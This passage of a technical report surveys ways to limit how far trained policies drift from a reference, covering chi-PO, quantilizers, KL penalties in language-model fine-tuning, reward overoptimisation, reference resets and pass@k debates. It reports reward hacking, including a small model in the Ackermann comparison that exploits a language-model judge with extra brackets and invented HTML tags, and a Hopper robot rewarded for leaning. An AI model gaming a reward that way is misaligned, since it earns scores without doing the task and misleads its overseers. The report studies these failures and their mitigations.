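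χPO needs only a one-line change to DPO, replacing the log ratio with the sum of the ratio and its log. Huang and colleagues compared the two on summarising online posts, using a model with a billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
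| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the error of three training runs. χPO's advantage appears when training is longer or λ is lower. Some of that is expected, because at the same λ χPO applies a second penalty on top of the KL penalty, and its policy also stayed closer to the reference in KL. The results are good evidence that a poor setting harms χPO less than DPO, but they don't show that χPO produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

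A penalty on D also discourages rare good actions, as CQL's failure in the maze of rooms and corridors showed. The combined penalty helps most when a high reward estimate for a rare action is probably wrong.

### Capping the ratio directly

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simpler limit, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer ranks β's actions by estimated reward and picks at random, in β's proportions, from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), so it never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as β does.

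A 0.1-quantilizer can have a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from β, which is over the half-nat limit in the earlier examples. Yet it takes a one-in-a-million action at most once in 100,000 times, while the half-nat limit allows 5%. If that action does a million units of damage, the average damage is 1 under β, at most 10 under the quantilizer and up to about 50,000 under the KL limit. For any measure of damage that is never negative, a q-quantilizer's expected damage is at most 1/q times β's, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

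EMaQ's policy takes the best of N draws from a model of β. It has the same kind of cap, with N in place of 1/q. Both methods can work from samples without estimating any action's probability.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains when the cap gives the best guarantee. Suppose the true reward is the estimated reward minus some hidden loss, and the average hidden loss under β is at most k. A quantilizer's true reward is then at least its estimated reward minus k/q, and no policy with the same cap has a better guarantee. This assumes the estimate is never too low. If some of β's actions have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may drop them, and when hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of β has any guarantee. If the hidden loss of each action has a known maximum, either imitating β or maximising the estimated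 reward gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

Carey also points out that a policy that chooses one action from a continuous range has no such guarantee, because its density ratio at that action is infinite. This applies to SPOT's deterministic policy and to other methods that choose a single action by adding an imitation term to the reward.

Quantilizers had mixed results in practice. Carey tested them on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, such as one that rewarded the one-legged Hopper robot for leaning forward instead of for moving. The quantilizers cloned the demonstrations with the highest flawed reward. On the true reward, they did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks. Compared with cloning all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those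 was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The trained networks only approximate the ideal quantilizer, so they may lose its guarantee.

A cap on each decision also becomes weaker over a sequence of decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action up to ten times as likely as it is under β, so if it chooses separately at each of six steps, it can make a particular sequence up to a million times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Applying the cap to whole plans avoids this multiplication but limits the improvement, since a good plan that β follows once in a million times can become at most ten times as common.

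## What does a KL penalty cost when language models are trained?

Most developers of language models use a KL penalty over the whole answer, and caps on probability ratios are rare. How much the penalty hurts training depends on how far developers can trust the reward. When the reward comes from a learned model or from another language model that judges the answer, the penalty usually improves the result. When a program can check the answer, the penalty often slows learning, and many developers have weakened or dropped it.

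### The usual objective

Training starts from a model that already writes reasonable answers. A frozen copy of it serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref. The model in training, π, writes an answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward r(x, y). The aim is to maximise

average over prompts and π's answers of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

The best policy has the same exponential form as in offline reinforcement learning, with π_ref in place of the behavior policy β. Papers on language models usually use β for the weight that this report calls λ.

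Unlike an offline learner, a language model in training keeps writing new answers and getting a reward for each one, so the main danger is a wrong reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model. It is usually trained on answers from an early version of the language model, and it becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from those answers. Reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards* uses a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even a checker like this may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

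The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence adds up along the answer:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average over π's answers of Σ [log π(token | text so far) − log π_ref(token | text so far)]

A divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to apply the penalty. The older one subtracts it from the reward. The other adds it to the training loss, as in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the most common algorithm for verifiable rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With λ = 0.001, the penalty for a divergence of 100 nats is then equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation in reward, so a long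 answer can move far from the reference with little penalty.

### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

The simplest way to use a reward is EMaQ's: draw n answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. If no two answers tie, an answer that beats a fraction u of the reference's answers becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the log of that ratio gives the same formula as for EMaQ:

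KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Answers drawn | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.0 |

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound, because the exact divergence levels off as more answers are drawn if the reference model has few distinct answers. If the reference model gives the best answer half the time, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, no matter how many are drawn.

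### How true reward rises and falls with KL

The standard measurements are from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its "gold" scores served as the truth, and its preferences served as training data for smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

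best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the formula puts it back at its starting level at four times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and its gold score began to fall at a higher KL, so a KL budget that suits one method doesn't suit the other. Adding a KL penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, as stopping early would, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

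Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers Llama-3.1-8B trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with λ between 0 and 0.1. Measured by a stronger judge, reward hacking (earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward) was similar at every setting.

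The newest work asks how large the KL budget should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M human comparisons, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part is the bell-curve formula σ√(2ε) from offline learning. The M part is new. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more divergence can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to choose better answers. Multiplying the data by 500 therefore justifies only about 6 more nats.

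In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gain over all n up to 8,192 grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The results rule out fast growth with more data, but they barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms except with the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted sampled answers, without training a policy. Their proofs use the best possible proxy, for which the true reward levels off without falling, so they don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

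### Training with a penalty, without one, and with resets

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give the most useful comparison of penalties in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with their own penalty on the size of the training gradient, which leaves the model free to move away from the reference model. The scores below are win rates against reference answers for instruction following, and percentages of correct answers for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

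| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, answer checker | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, answer checker | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
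| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty helped in every row with a learned reward or a judge. Without it, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. With a reliable checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. The gradient penalty did best throughout, so even where a KL penalty helps, it may not be the best protection. However, all these models are small.

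A *reference reset* replaces π_ref with the current policy from time to time, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stretch of training but not how far it moves in total. STR's small steps in offline learning use the same idea. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a fixed reference on summarising Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Resets raised the win rate from 62% to 78% for Pythia 1B, from 69% to 76% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54% to 70% for Qwen 0.5B, but left Qwen 1.5B at 82%. On the instruction-following task, resets were about as good as a fixed penalty for the two smaller models and worse for the largest, which scored 49.2 with resets and 52.8 with the fixed penalty.

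No fixed λ matched resets on the summaries, although in theory resets should have no advantage over a weaker penalty. If the reward stays the same, each reset multiplies the ideal policy by another factor of exp(r/λ), so i rounds give the same ideal policy as one round with a penalty of λ/i. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Late in each round, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to small changes in its parameters, and the reward model's predictions on the policy's own answers became more accurate. Their proof of this link assumes continuous actions, so for language models only the experiments support it.

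The reference policy is a proxy for the answers the reward model was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a penalty based directly on those answers. Its reward model keeps the part of the network that predicts the next token, so it can also estimate how likely a token was in its training data. The algorithm then lowers the value of tokens outside the support of that data, much as SVR does offline, so it too depends on the estimates for rare tokens.

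### Why many reasoning models train without the penalty

Several developers removed the penalty in 2025, when they began to train models on long chains of reasoning with verifiable rewards. *DAPO* (2025) argues that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Magistral* (2025) adds that its model diverged substantially despite the penalty, and that storing and running a reference copy wasn't worth the computation. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other projects that got strong results without the penalty, and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and also reported substantial gains.

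Direct comparisons suggest that a penalty of 0.001 is often too strong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with λ = 0.001, then continuing with either the same penalty or none. With the penalty, the model's divergence from the reference fell quickly towards zero, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving. In an ablation in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), λ = 0.0001 did better than λ = 0.001.

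A weak penalty can still prevent failures. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a penalty coefficient (λ) of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *APO* (2025), the reasoning of a model that answers questions about images improved faster without the penalty but later got worse, while the penalised model kept improving and did better on general benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) concludes that the best penalty strength differs by subject, and that models can do better at mathematics with a weak penalty or none.

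Resetting the reference during training offers a compromise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter version with λ = 0.001 and replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a much longer run, about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with λ = 0.0001. When the researchers simply extended the first stage, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. Resetting both the reference and the optimiser's internal state restored progress.

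Over the whole run, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These figures compare the final model with its starting point, so they also reflect new training data and other changes to the algorithm. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the right tags. In a shorter ablation, the small penalty slowed the loss of entropy, but no run isolates the effect of the resets on the final scores.

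### What the penalty does for diversity

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with a pass-or-fail reward, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores the same as one that keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers. The KL penalty favours keeping that variety, but only slightly at the usual weights.

Suppose the reference solves a problem by one correct method 30% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. A policy that never fails has a divergence of −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats if it keeps both methods in the same proportions, and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats if it uses only the first. With λ = 0.001, dropping the second method increases the penalty by 0.0003 in units of reward, which random variation in training can easily outweigh. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) similarly argues that as λ shrinks, the reward dominates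 the gradient and diversity is less protected. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of diversity to maximising average reward itself, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy.

Others propose using *forward KL*, KL(π_ref‖π), the direction that behaviour cloning uses. In the experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with the usual reverse KL or with no penalty solved fewer problems in repeated attempts and forgot earlier skills, while models trained with forward KL kept several styles of solution.

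Forward KL also lets weaker strategies lose probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that if the best strategy's reward exceeds every other's by at least Δ, the others together keep at most λ/Δ of the probability. But they lose probability much more slowly than under reverse KL. For example, if the reference uses two strategies equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and λ = 0.01, the weaker strategy keeps about 5% of the probability under forward KL and about 0.005% under reverse KL.

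An implementation detail blurs this comparison. Many programs estimate the reverse divergence by averaging, over sampled tokens,

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

This average is correct when the tokens come from π. But if the expression is differentiated as part of the loss, with the sampled tokens treated as fixed, its average gradient is that of forward KL at each token. Some runs described as using reverse KL may therefore have used a penalty closer to forward KL. The training loss for DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies the expression by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that produced the sample, which gives the correct gradient.

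### Does training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's existing answers more frequent, it acts much like a support constraint. Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

The case for sharpening began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Across several model families, trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses explain little of this result on GSM8K, where 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved had at least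 one answer with valid reasoning.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question, mostly with thousands of attempts each. The table shows how many questions only one of the two models solved.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only after training | Only before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B (version 2) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
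| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Two sets of samples from the same model would also differ on some hard questions, but with about as many gains as losses. Chance could explain the imbalance in the last two rows, but probably not in the others. ProRL, which comes from NVIDIA's long training programme, shows these losses despite being trained using a weak KL penalty with resets. The gains in reliability were still large. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

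There is also good evidence that training can add abilities. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) studies a model that finds routes through pictured mazes. The base model never solved mazes beyond a certain difficulty in 512 attempts, but after training it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes falling pass@256 to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. Some initially unsolvable problems became solvable, and restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

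The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that a long solution succeeds only if every step does. If each of 50 steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 8% of the time. Training that only sharpens existing skills can therefore let a model solve a problem it would almost never have solved before.

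The effect also depends on the problem and the length of training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and hurts when the correct answer appears but is less common. Ackermann and colleagues' results on harder mathematics fit this. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of training without a penalty, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), early training narrows the range of solvable problems and prolonged training can widen it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that all 29 GSM8K problems one small model newly got right after training were ones the base model could solve within 64 attempts, but that sustained training also brought a modest gain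 in reasoning.

### Is the KL penalty what holds the model back?

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that reverse KL keeps models inside the reference's support. At the penalty weights now in use, reverse KL is unlikely to be the main cause. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts. Raising its success rate to 96% requires a KL divergence of at least 8.5 nats from the base model. With λ = 0.0001, a divergence of 8.5 nats subtracts less than 0.001 from the reward, which is tiny compared with the reward for solving the problem.

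The larger obstacle is finding a correct answer at all. With 16 attempts per group, only about one group in 512 would contain a success on that problem. In every other group, all the rewards are zero, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gives guidance on a few problems at the edge of the model's ability until some attempts succeed. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did.

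### Why pass@k is an imperfect test of support

A language model gives every possible answer a positive probability, so an answer described as "outside the base model's support" is one that was too rare to find in the number of attempts made. Pass@k can only test whether the probability of success is above roughly 1/k. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 256 failures, and 0.04% after 8,192 failures.

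The sampling settings also limit which answers can appear. Yue and colleagues used a common rule that samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability at each step. An answer that needs a rarer token can therefore never appear, however large k is.

Guessing causes errors in the other direction. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning for most, but not all, of the hard AIME problems they checked by hand. Guessing is less of a problem with code, because a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

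Pass@k can also hide changes because it averages over problems. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, the two models each solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. A model can also lose a rare way of solving a problem without any change in pass@k, if it can still solve the problem another way.

### Protecting rare but useful tokens

Algorithms such as GRPO limit how much one update can reinforce a token. With the usual limit of 20%, training stops rewarding further increases once a token's probability has risen from 1% to 1.2%, whereas a token at 80% can reach 96%. DAPO and Magistral therefore use a higher upper limit, so that the probability of rare but useful steps can rise faster.

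*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) examines how ordinary training gradually eliminates rare tokens that start useful lines of reasoning. Protecting every rare token would also protect noise, but the useful ones have higher probabilities on average than the irrelevant ones, even among low-probability tokens. The method, Lp-Reg, filters out the presumed noise and penalises the policy for moving away from what remains. Training stayed stable for about 3,000 steps, and accuracy was 2.66 points higher than with the baselines. Like a support threshold, the filter can still discard a good token that is rarer than the noise.
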